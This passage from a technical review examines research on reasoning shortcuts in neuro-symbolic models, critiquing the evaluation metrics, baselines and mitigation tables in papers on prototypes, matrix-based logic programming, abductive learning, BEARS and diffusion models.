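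The plain neural network was in the same position, and its label F1 fell to 47. This suggests that CLIP's features work better on the new scenes, but a neuro-symbolic predictor could use the same features. On SDD-OIA, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used a smaller image network pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the features.

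The other problem is the measurement of CLIP's concepts. A model that predicts only labels has no concept outputs, so the team estimated its concepts with TCAV, a method for interpreting neural networks. For each concept, TCAV trains a linear classifier on the network's internal representation $h(x)$, using images with and without the concept. The weights of this classifier form a direction $v$. The team then counted the concept as present in an image if moving along $v$ would increase the network's output $f$:

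$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial h(x)}\cdot v>0$$

This measures how the concept would influence the output, not whether the image contains it. If $f$ were a linear function of $h$, the left side would be the same for every image, and TCAV would find a pedestrian in all of them or in none. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows that a low score doesn't prove that the network failed to detect pedestrians.

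The layer-by-layer results support the same conclusion. For the plain network on Kand-Logic, the measured concept F1 was between 31 and 34 at all seven layers, no better than chance. Yet the first layer works directly on the pixels, where the colors are visible, so it must still contain information that separates red from blue. CLIP's label F1 of 99 on the same task would also be very hard to reach without information about which colors and shapes match.

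Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that TCAV can be unreliable, even when its linear classifiers do well on new data. In the main text, they attribute the neural models' low collapse partly to TCAV noise, but in the appendix they warn that TCAV can overestimate collapse. Both effects are possible. When they measured the plain network's last layer on SDD-OIA with synthetic images, collapse rose from 0.43 to 0.99, while concept F1 changed only from 44 to 42.

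Bortolotti and colleagues state on their conference poster that rsbench tasks induce reasoning shortcuts in all models. The evidence is much stronger for the two neuro-symbolic frameworks than for the plain network and CLIP, because the frameworks predict concepts explicitly and feed those predictions directly into the rules. For the neural models, the linear classifiers' own predictions would be a better first measure, with the same classifiers fitted to an untrained network as a control.

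### Remedies still to test on these tasks

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists which of ten mitigations researchers have evaluated on each type of task. For BDD-OIA, it lists concept supervision, prototypes, abductive pseudo-labels and entropy maximisation as failing to prevent every shortcut. This standard is strict, as concept supervision fails it despite a gain of 21 points. The overview lists no BDD-OIA evaluation for the other six, which include multi-task learning, reconstruction, contrastive learning and disentanglement. For the Kandinsky task, concept supervision and prototypes pass, disentanglement fails, and the other seven are unevaluated.

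The list has no column for SDD-OIA, although that task would avoid several of the problems above. Its annotations are exact, and the generator records the bounding box of every object. An experimenter could therefore test disentanglement with perfect boxes and then with a detector's boxes, and the difference in results would show the effect of detection errors. Similarly, training with exact concept labels, and then with the left-turn labels corrupted to match those in BDD-OIA, would show how much of the failure on real frames comes from annotation errors and how much from the images.

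## Reading results for newer remedies

In 2023, no remedy on its own gave correct concepts on MNIST-EvenOdd in any of the three frameworks. In 2025, Andolfi and Giunchiglia got correct concepts in all three with prototypes, which classify an image by its distance to the average embedding of a few labelled examples.

### Prototypes on digits and shapes

For MNIST-EvenOdd they labelled one image of each digit. That makes ten annotations, compared with roughly 3,360 for the 4s and 9s in 2023. For Kand-Logic they labelled nine shapes, one for each combination of shape and color. Their main baseline, pretraining, first trains an ordinary concept extractor on the same labelled images and on altered copies of them (223 per digit and 163 per shape-color pair). All scores come from ten seeds:

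| Measure | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, concept F1: no labelled images | 4 ± 5 | 4 ± 4 | 5 ± 4 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, concept F1: pretraining | 55 ± 28 | 42 ± 28 | 39 ± 25 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, concept F1: prototypes | 96 ± 4 | 98 ± 1 | 95 ± 3 |
| Kand-Logic, concept F1: no labelled images | 25 ± 6 | 20 ± 4 | 22 ± 6 |
| Kand-Logic, concept F1: pretraining | 91 ± 0 | 90 ± 1 | 90 ± 1 |
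| Kand-Logic, concept F1: prototypes | 94 ± 1 | 92 ± 2 | 90 ± 1 |
| Kand-Logic, label F1: pretraining | 80 ± 1 | 76 ± 6 | 74 ± 4 |
| Kand-Logic, label F1: prototypes | 99 ± 0 | 88 ± 11 | 78 ± 3 |

On Kand-Logic, most of the gain in concept F1 comes from the labelled shapes, since pretraining does nearly as well as prototypes, which mainly improve label predictions. The models without labelled shapes are also a weak baseline because they failed to learn the task. Their label accuracy was 50% and their label F1 was 33 or 34, which is what a network scores if it gives the same answer to every input. Their poor concepts are therefore not evidence of a shortcut. In the 2024 rsbench experiments, DeepProbLog had the same concept F1 of 25 but a label F1 of 87.

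Prototypes have a larger advantage on MNIST-EvenOdd, but its size depends on how the baseline uses its ten images. Alternating pretraining with ordinary training, one epoch at a time, gave a concept F1 of 94 with the semantic loss, 81 with DeepProbLog and 19 with Logic Tensor Networks. Pretraining followed by continued supervision gave 71, 81 and 64, respectively. Prototypes beat the better of these two baselines for each framework by 4, 15 and 31 points.

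Part of that gain may come from the network, because the prototype models use a four-block convolutional network with batch normalisation, while the baselines use the rsbench extractor, which may read both digits together. For Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia changed the baselines to separate the concepts as the prototype models do, but they describe no such change for MNIST-EvenOdd. The comparison lacks a control that trains the four-block network with an ordinary output layer on the same ten images.

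### Why labelled anchors help

An ordinary output layer is a close relative of a prototype classifier. For an embedding $z$ and a centroid $m_v$,

$$-\lVert z-m_v\rVert^2=2m_v^\top z-\lVert m_v\rVert^2-\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every value $v$, so it cancels when the network turns distances into probabilities. The rest is a linear layer with weights $2m_v$. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that the framework's loss moves each embedding relative to the centroids, and they contrast this with standard networks. But a standard linear layer produces a gradient of the same form, with its own weights in place of the centroids.

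The models differ in where these weights come from. A standard network can adjust them freely, so it can learn to output 3 for every 6. In a prototype model, the weights for 6 come from the embedding of the labelled 6. To classify other 6s as 3s, the network would have to place them closer to the labelled 3 than to the labelled 6, although they look more like the labelled 6.

This works only if images of the same concept cluster together. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled example per value leaves as few shortcuts as annotating every occurrence, assuming that all images of a digit lie nearest to the same centroid and that different digits have different centroids. On MNIST-EvenOdd, that assumption alone excludes every shortcut except the even-odd exchange. They don't prove that training on sums produces such clusters, so the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

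Missing examples lower concept F1 considerably. On Kand-Logic, leaving one of the six shape and color values without an example lowered it from 94 to 65 with DeepProbLog, from 92 to 73 with the semantic loss and from 90 to 64 with Logic Tensor Networks. With two values missing, the scores were 42, 55 and 41, compared with about 33 for guessing among three values.

### An apparent loss of label accuracy

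With the semantic loss on MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes seem to do serious damage to the labels, because label F1 fell from 99 to 74. However, label accuracy fell only from 99% to 97%. The test set contains three sums: 6, 10 and 12. If the average also includes a fourth label that never occurs, that label has an F1 of 0, and a network scoring 98.5 on the real sums gets

$$\frac{3\times98.5+0}{4}\approx74$$

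The same calculation fits the results for Logic Tensor Networks, which had an accuracy of 91% and a label F1 of 71. So the loss very probably comes from the averaging, and a confusion matrix for the labels would show whether it does.

This also affects a conclusion about Abductive Learning, the framework that trains on concept vectors inferred from the labels. With pretraining and supervision, it reached a concept F1 of 93 but a label F1 of 17, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia conclude that its concepts are poorly aligned with the final task. But its label accuracy was 90%, and the F1 of 17 could also come from averaging over three well-predicted labels and about 14 that never occur and are scored as zero.

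### Prototypes on driving scenes

For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames with all 21 concepts, a total of 2,646 yes-or-no answers. Concept F1 rose from 8 to 16 and collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35. Label F1 fell from 61 to 41, and here label accuracy fell too, from 77% to 63%.

These concept scores are not on the 2023 scale, where DeepProbLog had 39.4 without any mitigation. One baseline in the new experiment has a concept accuracy of 83% beside an F1 of 5. Both can't be true if F1 averages the scores for "present" and "absent", so it probably covers "present" alone. Suppose a concept is present in a share $p$ of the frames and a network decides by tossing a coin. Its F1 for "present" is then

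$$\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12}$$

Guessing each concept by coin toss would give an F1 of about 17, averaged over the published training frequencies of the 21 concepts. A network that marks every concept as present would score about 20. On this reading, prototypes improved concept F1 from below chance to roughly chance. The lower collapse doesn't change this reading, because a coin toss also uses every value.

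The annotations also make the task harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show a frame in which people are crossing but "person" is marked as absent, because the car had stopped for a red light. The concept seems to mean "a person who made the car stop". Such people look the same as other pedestrians, so clusters based on appearance can't separate them.

Their list of concept frequencies also shows the large turning counts under left turns, while the 2023 list shows nearly proportional counts under right turns. At least one list has left and right swapped.

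### Rules as a matrix

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, by Akihiro Takemura and Katsumi Inoue, changes how the network and rules are joined and needs no concept labels. An atom is a statement that can be true or false, such as "red light". The network gives each of $N$ atoms a degree of truth, and the vector $w$ lists these degrees followed by those of the negations. Each row of a matrix $Q$ marks what one rule requires, and a second matrix $D$ marks which atom each rule derives. The derived degrees are

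$$h=\min\big(1,\;D\,(1-\min(1,\;Q(1-w)))\big)$$

and training compares them with the known labels by cross-entropy. In the driving example, "red light" has degree 0.9 and "pedestrian" has 0.2, and each is enough to derive "stop". The formula adds the two and caps the result at 1, so "stop" gets 1, compared with 0.92 in DeepProbLog.

Constraints go into the same matrix as the rules. For example, "a red light and a green light exclude each other" becomes a rule that derives an extra atom $z$ from "red light", "green light" and "not $z$", and training sets the target for $z$ to 0. By the paper's own dimensions, $R$ rules and $K$ constraints need a matrix of size $(R+K)\times(2N+2)$. This has $2(R+K)$ more entries than the two matrices it replaces, although the paper presents the single matrix as a saving in storage.

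If every atom is exactly 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary logic. A network that sets "red light" to 1 for pedestrians still derives "stop", so the definite shortcuts remain optimal and any benefit must come from training.

The results on MNIST-Half agree with this. On the original task, the matrix method had a digit accuracy of 41.1%, the same as NeurASP's, as one would expect from a shortcut. Adding the pair 0 + 2 leaves only the correct map, but accuracy rose only to 68.3%. It took two more pairs, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, to reach 99.5%.

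The comparison with NeurASP depends heavily on how the rules are written. NeurASP scored 97.4% with 0 + 2 added when its rules listed the allowed digit pairs, but 41.1% when they stated the addition as a formula. The illustrative rules for the matrix method include only one pair per sum, such as 2 and 3 for 5. If the real matrix did the same, each sum would determine both digits and the task would have no shortcut. The score of 41.1% suggests that it didn't, but it is worth checking the code before repeating the comparison.

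Another task leaves all 6s unlabelled and supplies the rule "if the image looks like a 9 upside down, it is a 6". DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss recognised none of the 6s, and Logic Tensor Networks recognised 7.8%. The matrix method recognised 92.3%, and DeepStochLog, which uses stochastic grammars, recognised 97.7%. When 9 was the unlabelled digit, the matrix method scored 65.6% and DeepStochLog 96.2%. A network can satisfy the rule by never classifying the rotated image as a 9. Takemura and Inoue argue that the matrix encoding can satisfy it only by classifying the digit, but on 77.7% of the rotated 6s the matrix method did not classify the image as a 9.

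### Modulo addition as a harder test

The paper's appendix contains a more informative test of shortcuts, in which the label is the sum of two digits modulo $k$. Digits with the same remainder are then interchangeable. For $k=9$, a network can read every 0 and every 9 as 0 without changing a label. If it reads each such group as one of its members, it gets exactly $k$ of the ten digits right, for an accuracy of about $10k$%. The following digit accuracies are for 25,600 training examples:

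| $k$ | Expected | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks | NeurASP | Matrix method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 29.2 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 28.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 33.1 | 30.4 |
| 6 | 60 | 55.8 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 46.4 |
| 7 | 70 | 71.3 | 63.8 | 63.9 | 68.4 | 54.0 |
| 8 | 80 | 78.8 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 61.6 |
| 9 | 90 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 63.5 |

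DeepProbLog comes close to the expected accuracy every time, so it learned nearly everything the labels determine. The matrix method falls 10 to 27 points short but is much faster, taking about 144 seconds per run compared with more than 3,000 for DeepProbLog.

For $k=2$, 5 and 10, every method scored below 18%. These values divide 10, so the ten digits are spread evenly over the remainders. If an untrained network gives every digit the same probability, the remainder of the sum is also uniform, and it stays uniform if the network changes its prediction for only one of the two digits. The label loss therefore gives the network no initial gradient to follow.

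On standard digit addition, the matrix method was 88.5% accurate. The Gödel operator scored 82.9%, the product operator 91.7%, and the product computed with logarithms 90.5%. Łukasiewicz logic, which the matrix formula resembles, scored 87.5%. But another table in the paper gives the matrix method 95.4% on the same task. This 6.9-point gap is larger than most of the differences between operators, and neither table reports a spread.

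### Abductive pseudo-labels and smoothing

In 2024 Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues proved, according to Marconato and colleagues, that smoothing reduces the risk of wrong concepts, and that Abductive Learning reduces it compared with other approaches if its distance between concept vectors is always zero. Bounds on this risk can apply to networks that have not reached the best label likelihood, which the counting theory doesn't cover.

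With a zero distance, every pair of digits with the right sum is equally near. If training picks one at random on standard addition, the true digit becomes the most frequent pseudo-label over many pairs, because it is always among the candidates and any other digit is sometimes impossible. For instance, a 7 beside a 9 can't be labelled 6, because no digit added to 6 makes 16.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, a 6 appears only beside 0 and 4. The values 1 to 6 are possible for it in both pairs, so they tie, and choosing among them at random can't identify the right one.

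Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested Abductive Learning on this task and found a concept F1 of 3. The score rose to 64 with supervision on the ten labelled images and their altered copies, to 89 with pretraining, and to 93 with both. The framework can evidently make good use of labelled images, but the pseudo-labels alone didn't remove the shortcut.

*Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) and *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) continue this approach, and the second cites the first as a remedy for reasoning shortcuts. MNIST-EvenOdd without labelled images would be a suitable test for both, since the plain version of the approach fails in that setting.

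### Concepts annotated by foundation models

Pretrained models can add substantial noise to concept annotations, according to the overview, which draws on a 2025 study by Debole and colleagues. Marconato and colleagues still expect pretraining on captioned images to separate elementary concepts such as color and shape, because captions mention them so often. Newer models may be more accurate, so the error rate needs measuring again for each model and concept.

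Average accuracy is a poor guide to that noise when a concept is rare. In the published frequencies for BDD-OIA, "person" is present in 0.72% of the training frames. Suppose a model recognises 95% of these frames and is also right on 95% of the others. The share of its "person" annotations that are correct is

$$\frac{0.0072\times0.95}{0.0072\times0.95+0.9928\times0.05}\approx12\%$$

so about seven in eight are false alarms. Being right on 99.5% of the frames without a person would raise the share to 58%.

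BDD-OIA is unsuitable for measuring this noise because a model that correctly marks every visible pedestrian would disagree with annotators who marked only those that made the car stop. SDD-OIA avoids this problem because its annotations are exact, but a model's error rate may differ between rendered and real scenes.

### Methods that identify doubtful concepts

Where shortcuts remain, a model can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains several concept extractors and averages their outputs. One loss term encourages the extractors to learn different shortcuts, and another spreads their predictions. Takemura and colleagues describe BEARS as a way of detecting and mitigating shortcuts, but according to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, this uncertainty does not reduce them.

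On MNIST-Half, an ensemble can improve calibration without improving concept accuracy. Three maps fit the task, which take the digits 2, 3 and 4 to (2, 3, 4), (3, 2, 3) or (4, 1, 2). Suppose an ensemble has one extractor for each map. All three agree on 0 and 1, so the ensemble is certain about those digits. For an image of a 2, it gives the true value a probability of 1/3, and if it picks among the tied values at random, it is right a third of the time. Its confidence then matches its accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated. A single network that learns one of the three maps at random is also right about a 2 a third of the time on average, but it is always certain.

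The average must be over complete concept vectors. For a 2 and a 3, the three extractors predict (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), which all add up to 5. Averaging the probabilities for each digit separately and then treating the digits as independent lowers the probability of the correct sum from 1 to 1/3.

According to the overview, BEARS makes models considerably more aware of their shortcuts on several tasks and outperforms other Bayesian methods at this, such as dropping random parts of a network at test time. Ensembles of five to ten extractors were enough in practice. On MNIST-EvenOdd, each digit has six possible readings among the 36 fitting maps, so six extractors would cover every reading of every digit.

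Neurosymbolic diffusion models, by van Krieken and colleagues, need only one network. They start with every concept masked and fill in the values over several steps. Each step treats the concepts as independent, but later steps depend on the values already filled in. Suppose the task is to predict whether two bits differ, and in a given input they do. The network can set the first bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability and then give the second bit the opposite value, so it remains uncertain about both bits but always predicts the right label. A network that predicts both bits independently with probability 0.5 gets the label right only half the time.

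The overview reports that the diffusion model matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy outside the training distribution. Higher concept accuracy would be a benefit beyond awareness of shortcuts, but it does not show that the model avoids them. The labels are still consistent with several interpretations of the concepts, and something else, such as the entropy term in the diffusion loss, may favour the better ones. A comparison should therefore report calibration and concept F1 separately, and include a single ordinary network as well as BEARS.

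Awareness can also raise concept accuracy indirectly, by showing which concepts to annotate. With an ideal ensemble on MNIST-EvenOdd, annotating one even digit settles all five even digits. The extractors then disagree only about odd digits, so the second annotation goes to one of those and settles the rest. Someone choosing the second digit at random would pick another even one, and learn nothing new, four times out of nine.

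### The overview's table of tested remedies

Marconato and colleagues summarise the evidence in a table of ten mitigations and four task families: digit addition and its variants, Kandinsky, Clevr and BDD-OIA. In the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, a tick means a mitigation "prevents all RSs" (reasoning shortcuts), a cross means it fails to, and a question mark means it has not been evaluated. Of the 40 cells, 9 have a tick, 5 a cross and 26 a question mark. Digit addition has 5 question marks, BDD-OIA 6, Kandinsky 7 and Clevr 8. Rule editing, smoothing and contrastive learning have question marks in all four columns.

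Several marks for digit addition are hard to reconcile with the experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd:

| Mitigation | Mark for digit addition | Concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Tick | 0.0 to 0.1 in 2023, 1 to 7 in 2025 |
| Abductive pseudo-labels | Tick | 3 |
| Concept supervision | Tick | 0.1 to 21.5 with 4 and 9 annotated |
| Prototypes | Tick | 95 to 98 |
| Entropy maximisation | Question mark | 0.1 to 53.9 in 2023 |
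| Disentanglement | Question mark | 0.1 to 0.3 in 2023 |

The tick for reconstruction also contradicts the overview's text, which says that reconstruction cannot prevent every shortcut and gives a relabelling of digits as an example. For digit addition, the tick would be correct only for a version of the task that has no shortcuts left once each digit gets its own value. The tick for concept supervision is easier to defend, because annotating every digit would certainly work, but the table doesn't give the number of annotations required. Reconstruction does deserve its tick in another column, which records whether a mitigation is guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts.

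The question marks for entropy maximisation and disentanglement don't reflect the 2023 experiments. Disentanglement could have two different marks, because it removed every shortcut from standard addition but failed on MNIST-EvenOdd. A single column for all variants of digit addition can't show both results.

Some other cells in the table need context. Prototypes have a tick for Clevr, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia did not test them there, and the row cites the original 2017 paper on prototypical networks, which predates research on reasoning shortcuts. Contrastive learning has a question mark for Clevr, although *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* tested it there in 2025. Those models learned their own rules, which may be why the table omits the result. No experiment could resolve the question mark for rule editing on digit addition, because the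 rules of addition are fixed.
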